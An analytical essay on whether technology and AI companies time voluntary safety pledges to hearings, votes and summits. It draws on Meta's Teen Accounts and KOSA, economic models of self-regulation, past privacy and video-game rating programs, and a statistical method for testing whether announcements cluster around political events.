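# Are voluntary tech safety commitments timed to the legislative calendar?

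## What counts as a pledge, and what its date can show

On September 17, 2024, Meta announced Instagram Teen Accounts, a set of stricter default settings for teenagers. A committee of the US House of Representatives was due to vote the next day on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill that would require platforms to take reasonable care to design products that do not harm children. The committee approved the bill, and people argued over whether Meta had timed its announcement to the vote.

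Technology platforms and AI companies often promise safety measures within days of a hearing, a vote or an international summit. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment, or pledge, if no law in force requires the company to take the measure. This excludes some measures that look like pledges in the news, such as the product changes Meta agreed to in August 2026, when it settled with US states that had accused it of designing its platforms in ways that harm children. The settlement forces Meta to make those changes and pay billions, according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026). Some of the changes may resemble ones Meta once made by choice, but it can no longer withdraw them at will.

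The same feature can be a pledge in one country and a legal requirement in another. In *Our statement in response to Meta's announcement to introduce teen accounts* (2024), the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, welcomed the new settings "following our engagement with them" and noted that its Children's code already calls for high-privacy defaults on children's accounts. No US federal law called for such defaults at the time.

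A list of existing protections is not a new pledge either. On November 17, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on dangers to children on the gaming platform Roblox. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson's response that Roblox requires age checks for chat, gives users under 16 protective defaults and blocks images in chat. The statement promised nothing new, but a hasty reader might record it as three pledges dated to the hearing.

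### Four kinds of pledge

Pledges differ in form, and for anyone studying their timing the most useful difference is who sets the date.

A company chooses when to make its own product announcements. Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024) went online at 5 a.m. Pacific time, 26 hours before the committee session began at 10 a.m. Eastern time the next day, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 16 Bills, Full Committee*. Nobody outside Meta had to agree to that hour, so the date of a product announcement can reveal more about the company than the date of a joint signing. Even so, there may be several dates to choose from. Meta applied the settings to new sign-ups at once, planned to start moving existing teenagers over the following week, and allowed 60 days to finish in the first four countries. The announcement came before the vote, but the day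 most existing users received the protection probably came after it, so the timing depends on which date is counted.

A joint pledge brokered by a government is a text that several companies accept together after talks with officials, as seven AI companies did at the White House in July 2023. The government usually picks the date and announces the pledge.

Companies also sign commitments at international summits. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to a common set of promises about their most advanced models. The host had set the date long before anyone knew which companies would sign.

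A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an early one in September 2023. A company normally chooses when to publish its framework, but an earlier pledge can set a deadline. The Seoul signatories promised frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so a framework that came out that month may have been published to keep that promise. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework, so a new one from such a company now counts as a pledge only where it goes beyond the law.

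### The legislative calendar

The legislative calendar is the series of dated steps by which a bill becomes law and comes into force. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual order of these steps and notes that many bills do not follow it.

A hearing is a meeting at which a committee questions invited witnesses. Nobody votes on a bill there, and a bill can advance without one. But hearings attract the press, and companies know about them in advance. Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* notes that the chair of nearly every House committee must give at least a week's public notice of the date and subject. That gives a company enough time to move an announcement, but far too little to build a product like Teen Accounts.

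At a markup, committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The Energy and Commerce Committee marked up KOSA on September 18, 2024, a day after Axios' *Energy and Commerce to take on KOSA* (2024) reported that it would. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win a majority, so a pledge made the day before has little chance of stopping the committee vote. A company that wants to affect the law at that stage can more realistically try to influence the wording of amendments and the party leaders who decide what happens next. *Pair of Child Online Safety Bills Advance* (Miller, 2024) reported that KOSA and a companion privacy bill both left the committee by voice vote despite Meta's announcement.

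A floor vote is a vote of the whole House or Senate, and many bills that clear a committee never get one. The Senate passed a package containing KOSA by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House leadership did not bring it up for a vote that year (Singh, 2025, *Meta expands 'Teen Accounts' to Facebook, Messenger*). The two chambers must also agree on identical text. In June 2026 the House passed a child-safety package by 267 to 117, but it lacked the duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then unanimously approved its own version of KOSA on August 5 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). After each of these votes, a company could still try to weaken or delay the bill.

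The Senate can skip much of its procedure by unanimous consent, in which a senator asks to take up a bill and the chamber proceeds at once if nobody objects. This can happen with little public warning, so outsiders have trouble timing anything to it. Scheduled events can also change. The Senate unanimously passed a children's privacy bill on March 5, 2026, the day a House committee had planned to mark up the House version. According to IAPP's *US Energy and Commerce Committee advances KIDS Act to full House vote*, the committee chairman pulled that version from the agenda because negotiations were going well. Anyone matching pledges to events therefore needs to know what was scheduled when the company acted, as well as what took place.

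The last step is the effective date, when a law's duties begin to apply, which may be long after the president signs it. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, for example, gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing intimate images posted without consent. A company that set up the process in the tenth month was ahead of the deadline but still complying with a law.

Some votes are hard to spot on a calendar because the bill is part of another bill. By November 2026, Mollenkamp reported, senators had put a measure on lawsuits by victims of online child abuse into an amendment to the annual defense bill, so the vote that mattered to platforms would be a vote on the defense bill.

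The government hosting a summit sets the date months ahead and invites companies, and the meeting ends with declarations and signatures but no vote on a bill. A pledge signed at a summit is necessarily close to it in time, so the closeness is not evidence about motive. It is more useful to ask whether a binding rule was pending somewhere at the time, and whether the companies or the host cited the pledge when arguing about that rule.

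### Five explanations for a date near an event

One explanation is forestalling, in which a company makes a pledge to prevent, delay or weaken a law. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, accused Meta in comments to Aleteia, a Catholic news site, of adopting the least burdensome part of the bill, private accounts by default, to escape the rest. Comparing the pledge with the bill can partly test this explanation. If the company offers the less burdensome provisions and omits the more burdensome ones, such as legal liability, forestalling becomes more likely, though a company that simply did the easy things first would produce the same pattern. Better evidence would be an internal document in which the company gives the bill as its reason, or a lobbyist telling lawmakers that the pledge makes the bill unnecessary. Lobbying alone is weaker evidence. *Meta Lobbies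 Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026), a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, is good evidence that Meta wanted to change KOSA's terms, but it does not connect that effort to any safety announcement.

The company may instead be preparing for a law that a legislature has already adopted. This is anticipatory compliance, and it is fairly easy to recognize because the features match particular clauses, arrive shortly before the effective date, and appear first or only where the law applies. The British regulator's statement suggests that compliance partly explains Teen Accounts, although the Children's code was already in force, so Meta was not complying in advance. Meta also gave the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia the same 60-day schedule, which would be unexpected if British rules or the American bill were the only cause.

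Sometimes a government convenes the signing, so the company does not choose the date. Several companies then accept the same text on the same day, and officials publish the news. An invitation or a draft text sent weeks earlier would confirm that the government set the date. The company still decides whether to sign and how much to concede in the wording, so anyone looking for its motive should examine the negotiations rather than the date.

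A scandal or lawsuit can prompt both a pledge and a hearing. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* published internal research, leaked by the former Meta employee Frances Haugen, on Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Instagram announced break reminders and new parental controls that December, just before its head, Adam Mosseri, testified to a Senate panel. Daily Maverick quoted Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, calling them "half-measures on the eve of the hearing". Without the leak there might have been neither a hearing nor new features. To separate the effects of scandals and hearings, one can check whether companies responded just as fast to scandals that led to no hearing. Instagram's announcement came nearly three months after the first story and right before the testimony, which suggests that the scandal led to the features and the hearing determined when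 they were announced.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Instagram’s Protections for Teens Reinforce the Need for Safety-by-Design Regulation* (2024) lists the pressures Meta faced by 2024, including the Haugen leak, suits by more than 40 state attorneys general and the US Surgeon General's call for warning labels. The center argues that Meta responded to none of these and acted only when KOSA gained momentum. Meta denied that legal or regulatory pressure caused the changes, but the center does not find the denial credible. The center's argument about timing has some force, but it overlooks the features Meta introduced in December 2021, before KOSA existed.

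A pledge can also fall near a legislative date by coincidence. Congress alone took formal steps on child-safety bills in March, June and August 2026 and held the Roblox hearing in November, and state legislatures and foreign parliaments add many more dates. A company that announces something every few weeks will often land near one of them. The start of the school year is also an obvious time to launch a product for teenagers, and it falls just as Congress returns from its August recess. A launch plan that set the date before the committee published its schedule would be evidence of coincidence, as would equally frequent announcements in weeks when nothing was happening in Congress.

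These explanations can all be true at once. A company might build a feature because of a lawsuit, design it to satisfy a British regulator, and launch it a week early because of a vote in Washington.

### The date, the motive and the measure

People arguing about a pledge tend to conflate three questions, though answering one does not settle the others: whether the company chose the date with a legislative event in mind, whether it acted to avoid a law, and whether the measure is any good.

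Emails from 2021 show that Meta chose a date with Congress in mind, though for an internal reorganization rather than a safety pledge. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of a February 2026 article from The Verge, describes the emails, which came out in a lawsuit by New Mexico. Executives planned to bring the company's researchers on sensitive topics into one central group and to announce this shortly after Mosseri testified to Congress. Mosseri objected that the news would leak and "make it look like I was hiding something", and Meta announced the change before he testified. The motive in the emails was to avoid looking evasive, and nothing in the exchange concerned stopping a bill.

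Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sponsored KOSA in the Senate, inferred much more from the timing of Teen Accounts. In her office's *Blackburn Statement on Instagram Child Safety Changes Ahead of House KOSA Markup* (2024), she treated the timing itself as proof that the industry has no interest in protecting children. If Meta did pick the day, the safest conclusion is that it wanted people to notice the announcement that week, as companies do with all sorts of news. Showing that it meant to forestall legislation would take evidence of the kind described above, and showing indifference to children would take more still.

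*Senators ask Meta why it waited so long*, from Senator Brian Schatz's office, describes a letter that five senators later sent to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about a court filing. The filing alleges that the company had considered private accounts for teenagers in 2019. If the allegation is right, the idea came before the 2024 vote, but the vote may still have been the reason Meta acted on it.

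The timing of a pledge can be judged separately from the measure itself, since a suspicious date does not make the measure worse. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on Meta's New Teen Safety Features* (2024), its founder, James Steyer, called the announcement "transparently timed" but also described the features as long overdue and as ones his organization had campaigned for.

The quality of a protection depends more on whether it is a default change, which applies automatically, or a user tool, which a teenager or parent has to find and switch on, than on its timing. The break reminder that Instagram announced before the 2021 hearing was a user tool. At a trial in August 2026, a lawyer for the states pressed Mosseri on how few teenagers had used it at first, according to PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*. It would probably have had no more users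 if Instagram had launched it in a month without hearings.

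## Why companies make pledges when a law threatens

A company that pledges and pays for a safety measure to avoid a law must expect this to make campaigners push less hard or legislators stop listening to them. Economists have modeled this calculation since the 1990s. Their models were about pollution, but the reasoning applies to any costly protection that a legislature might impose.

### Making a campaign not worth its cost

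Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, describe a game in which companies first choose a level of self-regulation, meaning measures that no law requires. Citizens, or advocates acting for them, see that level and decide whether to organize. If they do, both sides lobby, and the lobbying determines the law. Organizing takes money and time, so advocates weigh this against how much a law would improve on what companies already do. The more companies do voluntarily, the smaller that improvement, and at some point it no longer justifies a campaign.

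Suppose a company can choose any level of user protection from 0 to 10 points. Each point is worth $1 million to the public. Providing q points costs the company q²/20, in millions of dollars, so each additional point costs more than the last. A law would require all 10 points. Advocates can spend $2 million campaigning for it, with a 50% chance of success.

If the company does nothing, the advocates can expect a $5 million benefit from their $2 million campaign, so they go ahead. The company then faces an even chance of a $5 million cost, or an expected cost of $2.5 million. If it instead pledges 6 points, a law would add only 4. An even chance of 4 points is worth $2 million to the advocates, so the campaign no longer brings more than it costs. The company has spent $1.8 million to avoid an expected cost of $2.5 million. A pledge of 3 points would not have stopped the campaign, because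 its expected benefit would still have been $3.5 million.

Advocates campaign if p(L − r) > c, where p is the chance of success, L is the level the law would require, r is the level the company pledges and c is the cost of campaigning. The smallest pledge that stops them is r* = L − c/p. This pledge grows as the law becomes more likely and shrinks as campaigning becomes more expensive. If the campaign cost $4 million, a pledge of 2 points would be enough to stop it.

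In this example, the public gets $6 million of protection, compared with an expected net gain of $3 million from campaigning ($5 million minus the $2 million cost). The public does at least as well with other numbers too, because the expected net gain from campaigning, pL − c, equals p times r*, which can never exceed r*. The original model is more complex, but in a 1998 version of the paper, Maxwell and colleagues also establish conditions under which self-regulation is a Pareto improvement, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses.

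All this assumes that the company keeps its promise. If the 6 points are less likely to last than the law was to pass, the public would have done better with the campaign. Advocates can start again when a company backs out, but organizing again takes money and effort, and they may have missed a favorable Congress. The problem is probably worse for software than for pollution, because a platform can undo a default setting with an update, while a factory has little reason to rip out new equipment once it is installed.

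The model also implies that a pledge made just before a vote must be larger to stop advocates. They compare the benefit of a law with the money they have yet to spend, and by the time a committee votes they have spent most of it. If the campaign in the example needs only another $500,000, it takes a pledge of 9 points to stop it. A company that wants to discourage advocates should therefore act before a bill has momentum. Instagram's Teen Accounts came late by this standard, though they might still have swayed party leaders, who had invested less in the bill.

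Maxwell and colleagues also tested the model against data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases as the threat grew. The measure is imperfect because members of these groups are also customers, neighbors and employees, whom a company may want to please for reasons unrelated to any law.

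### Bargaining with a regulator

Sometimes a government negotiates with companies instead of waiting for their offers. Economists call the result a voluntary agreement, and it resembles a joint pledge brokered by a government. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model a regulator and a polluter who bargain while a legislature might pass a law. A deal spares the company the risk of a stricter law and the regulator the risk of getting nothing. There is usually a range of terms that both sides prefer to no deal, and the side with more bargaining power gets terms closer to the ones it wants.

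If the 10-point law has an even chance of passing, the company in the example would accept up to about 7.1 points, which would cost it $2.5 million, the same as it expects to pay without an agreement. A regulator that counts the public's benefit minus the company's cost would settle for as little as 2.9 points. If the chance of the law rises to 80%, the range moves up to between 5.5 and 8.9 points. The probability of a law sets the range, and bargaining power determines where the agreement falls within it.

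In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) find that the threat of a sufficiently likely law can even produce the level of protection that is best for society, though it need not. An agreement is harder to reach with several companies than with one, because each would like the others to pay for the measures that keep the law away. This free-riding can prevent a deal altogether.

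Companies can also weaken the regulator's position before talks begin. In Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, the company first decides how much to do on its own, and the regulator then proposes an agreement. If the talks fail, the regulator asks the legislature for a law and can raise the chance of passage by working harder for it, for instance by gathering evidence. It keeps adding effort until

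γ′(p) = U(q*) − U(r).

Here γ(p) is the cost of securing a probability p of passage, γ′(p) is the cost of raising that probability a little further, and U is the net benefit to society. The right-hand side is the difference between the best level of protection, q*, and what the company already does, r. A larger pledge reduces that difference, so the regulator puts in less effort and the law becomes less likely to pass.

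Suppose that in the example the regulator's effort costs 5p² million dollars, and that in negotiations it can hold out for the most the company would accept. A pledge of 3 points then has opposite effects, depending on whether the regulator can make a deal:

| | No pledge | Pledge of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law if there is no agreement | 50% | 24.5% |
| Net benefit to society if a law is the only option | $1.25 million | $2.85 million |
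| Level the company accepts in an agreement | 7.1 points | 5.6 points |
| Net benefit to society with an agreement | $4.6 million | $4.0 million |

The pledge helps if the regulator can only seek a law, because the public keeps 3 points even when the bill fails and the regulator spends less effort on the bill. It hurts if the regulator would otherwise have negotiated, because the company now has less to fear and accepts only a weaker deal. Fleckinger and Glachant reach the same two conclusions in general terms. They also show that a pledge makes society neither better nor worse off if the regulator can change how strict the law is but not how likely it is to pass.

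Other models show gains from agreements. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby fighting over the bill, and concludes that an agreement is more efficient than the legal quota it replaces. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models companies, activists and a regulator over time, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Delay matters more for a fast-changing product than for a factory, because the product may do its harm before anyone regulates it.

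A company may also make a pledge because it wants a law. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, a 2003 article in the magazine *Regulation* by Thomas Lyon, who co-developed the 2000 model, gives the example of DuPont. In 1988 the chemical company volunteered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. DuPont had a lead in developing substitutes, and its promise suggested to governments that a ban would be affordable. Two years later they agreed to phase the chemicals out, which hurt DuPont's competitors more than DuPont. Lyon contrasts this with coordinated pledges by a whole industry, which are more often meant to prevent regulation. A safety pledge from a single company that already has the technology may therefore be a way of supporting the bill.

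### How voters, activists and officials react

The models assume that people who want a law will demand less once companies have acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this with experiments on voters, activists (reached with help from the conservation organization Audubon) and government officials. The researchers told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programs and measured how much they still wanted government regulation. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter public rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

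The result for officials is the most relevant to a legislature, since one might expect professionals to see through a modest offer. But officials in an experiment don't have to explain their answers to colleagues and voters, as they would if they dropped a real bill. People may also react differently to pledges about children or AI than to pledges about pollution.

The finding on participation gives companies a reason to sign together, although free-riding makes that difficult. It also implies that an announcement by one platform should weaken support for a bill covering all of them less than a joint announcement would. The House committee's approval of KOSA a day after Meta's announcement is consistent with this, but a single vote is weak evidence.

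### Online privacy, 1997 to 2011

Online privacy in the United States allows a longer test, because the threat of a law rose, faded and returned. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) traces the main self-regulatory programs that began in the late 1990s. The pressure came from Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, which had little power to write privacy rules but could ask Congress for a law.

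| Program | Began | What had become of it by 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group, for companies selling data that identifies or locates people | 1997 | Closed in September 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of more than 60 companies and associations | 1998 | No substantive activity after 2001 |
| BBBOnline Privacy Program, a seal for websites | 1998 | Stopped taking applications in 2007 |
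| Network Advertising Initiative, for companies that target online ads | 1999 | Fell from 12 members to two by about 2002, revived in 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative, an advertising and education campaign | 2000 | Handed its work to others in mid-2002 |
| Platform for Privacy Preferences, a format that lets browsers read privacy policies | 1997 (prototype) | In partial use, with many errors |
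| US-EU Safe Harbor, for companies importing European personal data | 2000 | Still running, with poor compliance |
| Industry programs under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act | 1998 (law) | Still running, with FTC oversight |

The data sellers' group and the browser prototype first appeared at FTC workshops in 1997, and the advertisers announced their initiative at another FTC workshop in 1999. The Privacy Leadership Initiative began in June 2000, shortly after the FTC asked Congress for privacy legislation. Within a year it announced a $30 million to $40 million campaign.

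After the threat faded, four of the five programs that industry ran alone faded too. The seal program lasted longest. Gellman and Dixon conclude that these programs were just enough to hold off regulators until the politics changed.

The dates alone do not prove that. The dot-com crash drove many internet advertising companies out of business in the same years, so the Network Advertising Initiative would probably have lost members anyway. Its revival is better evidence. When the FTC scheduled a meeting on targeted advertising in 2007, several companies joined or said they would. In 2008, when the FTC was interested again, the initiative drafted new principles and asked the public to comment on them, which it had not done with the old ones. A recovery in the advertising market might explain the new members, but not why the initiative rewrote its principles at that moment.

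Gellman and Dixon count a program's disappearance as a failure, which is a little too simple because a program may close when a law replaces it. In 2001 the Individual Reference Services Group gave that reason for closing, citing the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law. Gellman and Dixon call this deceptive because the act covered financial institutions, not the group's members. But the group had recently lost a lawsuit against the FTC over privacy rules issued under the act, and those rules restricted some of the data its members sold. The law seems to have affected the members more than Gellman and Dixon acknowledge, although it did not replace everything in the group's principles.

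A program can survive without working. A 2010 Carnegie Mellon study examined more than 33,000 websites that used a short version of browser-readable privacy policies and found errors on 11,176 of them. Many of the errors kept Internet Explorer from blocking cookies it should have blocked. Three studies of the US-EU Safe Harbor found that companies claiming to comply often did not. The Network Advertising Initiative required audits of its members, but Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone carried them out. For a time, the organization that enforced the initiative's rules was also a member.

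### Video games and Do Not Track

In December 1993 Senators Joe Lieberman and Herb Kohl held a hearing on violent video games, including *Mortal Kombat*. Two months later Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal ratings commission unless the industry produced an acceptable system of its own. Game companies formed a trade association, presented a plan to Congress in July 1994 and launched the Entertainment Software Rating Board that September. The board still rates games by age and describes their content on the label.

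At first the ratings did little to stop children from buying violent games. When the FTC sent unaccompanied teenagers into stores in 2000, 85% of them managed to buy a game rated for people 17 and over. The agency repeated the test and published the results, and by 2013 the figure was 13%. The ratings survived even though the legal threat had largely gone by then. In 2011 the Supreme Court had ruled that a California law against selling violent games to minors violated the right to free speech.

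This is the best case for the opposing reading, in which the threat of a law produces real standards faster than a statute would. The industry had a working system nine months after the hearing. A federal commission would have needed a law, appointments and rules, and might then have lost in court. Lyon similarly argues that industry self-regulation in general avoids a political fight, lets companies choose how to meet a goal, and leaves activists free to press for a law if the result disappoints them.

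The history of privacy law gives this reading less support. In June 1998 the FTC recommended a law to protect children's privacy online, and Congress passed one that October. It took effect in 2000, about as quickly as some of the voluntary programs got going, and is still in force. Congress passed no comparable law for adults in the following decade. Self-regulation may have prevented one, but Congress might never have passed one anyway, in which case even a weak program did the public little harm. Gellman and Dixon trace what happened to the programs, so their history can't show whether the bills would have passed without them.

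By 2010, FTC staff wanted a single browser setting that would let people refuse tracking across websites. They said that legislation, or possibly "robust, enforceable self-regulation", could create it. On February 23, 2012, the White House published a proposed Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. The same day, the Digital Advertising Alliance, a coalition of advertising trade groups, promised that its members would respect such a setting, called Do Not Track. They expected to have it working within about nine months.

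The alliance made its pledge without any agreement on what a website must stop doing when it received the signal, and it planned to keep allowing some data collection, including for market research. That spring Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. The alliance replied that it had promised to respect users' choices, not Microsoft's, and in October it said it would not penalize companies that ignored the default signal. It left the main talks on a technical standard in 2013. The group working on the standard closed in 2019 because too few companies had adopted the standard, and Apple removed the setting from its Safari browser the same year. Congress never passed the White House's privacy proposal.

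### Why the game ratings lasted

Console makers would not license unrated games and large stores would not stock them, so a publisher that left the ratings board's system lost much of its market, whereas a company that left a privacy program usually lost only the use of a logo. The BBBOnline seal shows that strict rules are not enough without this kind of leverage. The program verified companies' practices and handled complaints, which was more than most of its rivals did, but it had attracted only 244 companies by 2000. Gellman and Dixon suspect that its strictness discouraged other companies from joining.

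Cost also mattered. A rating adds a fee and some paperwork, but a publisher can still sell a violent game to adults. Do Not Track threatened the data that targeted advertising depends on, and the threat grew once a browser maker proposed turning it on by default. A tool that few users switch on costs a company little to support, but turning it on by default can take away much of the company's revenue, so an industry may readily promise the tool and still oppose the default.

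The ratings were also easier to check. Anyone can see whether a box carries a label, and the FTC could find out whether a store sold the game to a 14-year-old. With Do Not Track, an outsider could see the browser send the signal but not what an advertising company did with the data. Gellman and Dixon recommend deciding in advance how to measure success and having companies commit publicly and financially for a fixed number of years.

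A statute can also discourage companies from leaving self-regulatory programs. Under the children's privacy law, a company that leaves an approved industry program must still meet the legal standard, so it gains little by leaving. Gellman and Dixon note that the legal standard also makes the programs less attractive to join, since companies had mostly supported self-regulation to avoid one.

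## How to test whether pledges cluster around political events

On January 31, 2024, the heads of Meta, TikTok, Snap, Discord and X testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee about the sexual exploitation of children online. The chairman, Dick Durbin, said in his opening statement that several of the companies had "coincidentally" improved child safety within the past week, according to a transcript from Rev (2024). Axios' *What the Big Tech hearings really accomplished* (2021) had already reported that companies use hearings to time policy announcements. Neither Durbin nor Axios gave a count of what companies announce in other weeks. Without that count, Durbin's remark is weak evidence of timing, because a company that announces something every week will always have announced something in the week before a hearing.

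No published study appears to have tested whether technology companies' safety pledges cluster around political events. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines whether companies kept their promises, not when they made them. Political scientists have found that sustained bad press predicts changes to platforms' written rules, but they measured news coverage, not the time between those changes and hearings.

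Event coincidence analysis, a method from the earth sciences, would suit this question because it tests whether two kinds of event occur close together more often than they would by chance. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015) uses it to test whether floods trigger epidemics, and Siegmund, Siegmund and Donner (2016) published free software for it in *CoinCalc*. The method needs some changes before it works for pledges, but the basic procedure is simple.

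### The procedure

Researchers should list the political events before looking at any announcements, so that they don't add an obscure hearing just because a pledge happened to precede it. Congressional committees publish most of the information they need. For example, the Senate Judiciary Committee's page for *Hidden Harms* (2025) lists a subcommittee hearing on September 9, 2025, at 2:30 p.m. The list should also include hearings that were scheduled and later canceled, because a company can react only to what it knows at the time. Summits belong on a separate list because their hosts set the dates.

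The list of political events should match the subject of the pledges. J (2024), in *Red Herrings To Watch For At The Senate’s Child Safety Hearing*, counted the January 2024 hearing as the tenth on online child safety and teen mental health in less than three years. With a seven-day window for each hearing, ten hearings cover roughly 7% of that period. Adding every hearing on privacy, competition and AI could raise the share to a third or more, so many more announcements would fall near a hearing by chance.

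The next step is to list every safety announcement the company made in the same period, including routine ones. The company's newsroom is a better source than press coverage, because reporters are more likely to write about an announcement that comes right before a hearing. Lists of broken promises, like the one the advocacy group Accountable Tech issued ahead of Senate hearings on AI, leave out too many announcements to serve this purpose. Ideally, whoever collects and dates the announcements has not seen the list of hearings.

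The list of pledges should exclude promises made during testimony. Roll Call's *Under scrutiny, social media platforms make vague pledges to Congress* (2021) describes an October 2021 hearing at which YouTube, TikTok and Snap executives said they would provide internal research on how teenagers use their platforms. They were answering senators, so they could hardly have made these promises on another date.

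The third step is to set the event window, the number of days within which an announcement counts as close to a hearing. House committees generally give at least a week's notice, so the seven days ending with the hearing are a reasonable choice. Event coincidence analysis normally looks for an effect after its cause, but a company that has read the notice can respond before the hearing. The software from Siegmund and colleagues can also count days on both sides of an event, but the days after a hearing would test a different idea, that companies respond to what happened at the hearing.

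The base rate is the share of announcements that would fall inside the windows by chance. In the simplest version, it equals the share of days the windows cover. If a clearly larger share of announcements falls inside, their timing may be related to the political events.

The last step is to repeat the count with placebo dates, on which nothing relevant happened. One way is to move every hearing date back three weeks, which keeps it on the same weekday. In a busy year, some placebo dates will land near another real hearing and have to be dropped. If as many announcements fall near the placebo dates as near the real ones, the hearings probably do not explain the pattern. Hearings that the same committees held on unrelated subjects, such as aviation, also make good placebos because they follow the same congressional schedule.

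### Twelve announcements and twenty hearings

In an invented example, committees hold twenty relevant hearings in a year and a company makes twelve safety announcements. If the hearings' windows don't overlap, seven-day windows cover 140 of 365 days, or 38%. Two-day windows, which include the day before each hearing and the day itself, cover 40 days, or 11%.

If each announcement has the same chance p of falling inside a window, and the announcements are independent of each other, the probability that at least k of n fall inside is

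P(K ≥ k) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up from j = k to j = n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j announcements out of n. Suppose seven of the company's announcements fall inside the seven-day windows, and four of those also fall inside the two-day windows.

| | Seven-day windows | Two-day windows |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the year covered | 38% | 11% |
| Announcements expected inside by chance | 4.6 | 1.3 |
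| Announcements found inside | 7 | 4 |
| Probability of at least that many by chance | 13% | 3.5% |

Chance alone would produce seven or more out of twelve in about one year out of eight. The 13% is the probability of at least this much overlap if the dates are unrelated, not the probability that the company ignored the hearings, which also depends on what else is known about the company.

Researchers commonly treat a probability below 5% as evidence against chance. By that standard, the same twelve announcements show a cluster with one window but not the other, so a critic could report the two-day result and the company's defender the seven-day one. Trying both windows and reporting whichever shows a cluster also produces more false findings. Here, a company that pays no attention to hearings would show a cluster 3.5% of the time with the two-day window, 4.5% with the seven-day window, and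 about 7% with at least one of them. Trying more windows, or redefining what counts as a safety announcement, raises that figure. The remedy is to write down the window before counting, and preferably to publish it.

The overlap between windows matters too. Siegmund and colleagues give a formula for hearings that fall at random, so that some windows overlap and cover fewer days in total:

p = 1 − (1 − w/T)ᴺ

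Here w is the length of the window, T the length of the period and N the number of hearings. With twenty hearings and seven-day windows, p is 32% instead of 38%, and the probability of seven or more announcements falling inside the windows drops from 13% to 5.5%. Siegmund and colleagues warn that their approximation holds only when events are rare, and the hearings in this example are not rare. Since hearing dates are public, marking the windows on a calendar and counting the days they cover is safer.

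With so few announcements, the test can also miss a real pattern. If the company were twice as likely as chance to announce something inside a two-day window, there would still be only about a one in four chance of seeing the four announcements needed to show clustering. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the company doesn't time its announcements to political events. Several years of data would help. Adding other companies helps less than one might expect, because they may all be reacting to the same hearing.

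### Weekdays, recesses and bundled changes

The calculation above treats every day of the year as equally likely, but congressional committees tend to hold hearings midweek. The October 2021 hearing was on a Tuesday and the January 2024 hearing was on a Wednesday. Cantwell (2026) delivered *Ranking Member Cantwell Opening Statement* on a Thursday. Press offices also favor midweek announcements, and neither they nor committees do much in late December. Hearings and announcements would therefore overlap more than the simple base rate implies, even if nobody planned it.

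Counting only the days on which a company publishes can erase a result. Suppose all twenty hearings in the example are on Tuesdays, Wednesdays or Thursdays, so that the two-day windows fall entirely between Monday and Thursday. If the company also publishes only on those four days, it has 208 possible dates a year instead of 365, and the base rate rises from 11% to 19%. The probability of four or more announcements falling inside the windows rises from 3.5% to 18.5%. If, at the extreme, the company also published nothing during sixteen weeks of congressional recess, the probability would be 44%.

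Another common mistake is to count changes instead of posts. Companies often announce several changes in one blog post, so those changes share a date. If each of the twelve posts in the example contained three changes, 21 of the 36 changes would fall inside the seven-day windows. The formula would then give a probability of 1.2% instead of 13%, even though the company had published on the same days. Separate posts may also belong together if they come out a few days apart as parts of one campaign. *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (2020), which uses the same kind of analysis, similarly notes that when the windows around nearby days overlap, their results may not be independent.

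A permutation test deals with the weekdays and seasons directly. It leaves the hearings where they are and moves the announcements at random, many times, under rules that keep the company's normal habits:

1. For each post, list all dates in the same quarter that fall on the same weekday. If the company publishes less during recesses, keep only dates on which Congress had the same status, in session or away.
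2. Pick one of those dates at random for each post. Move posts from the same campaign together.
3. Count how many posts now fall inside an event window.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and see how often the count is at least as high as the real one.

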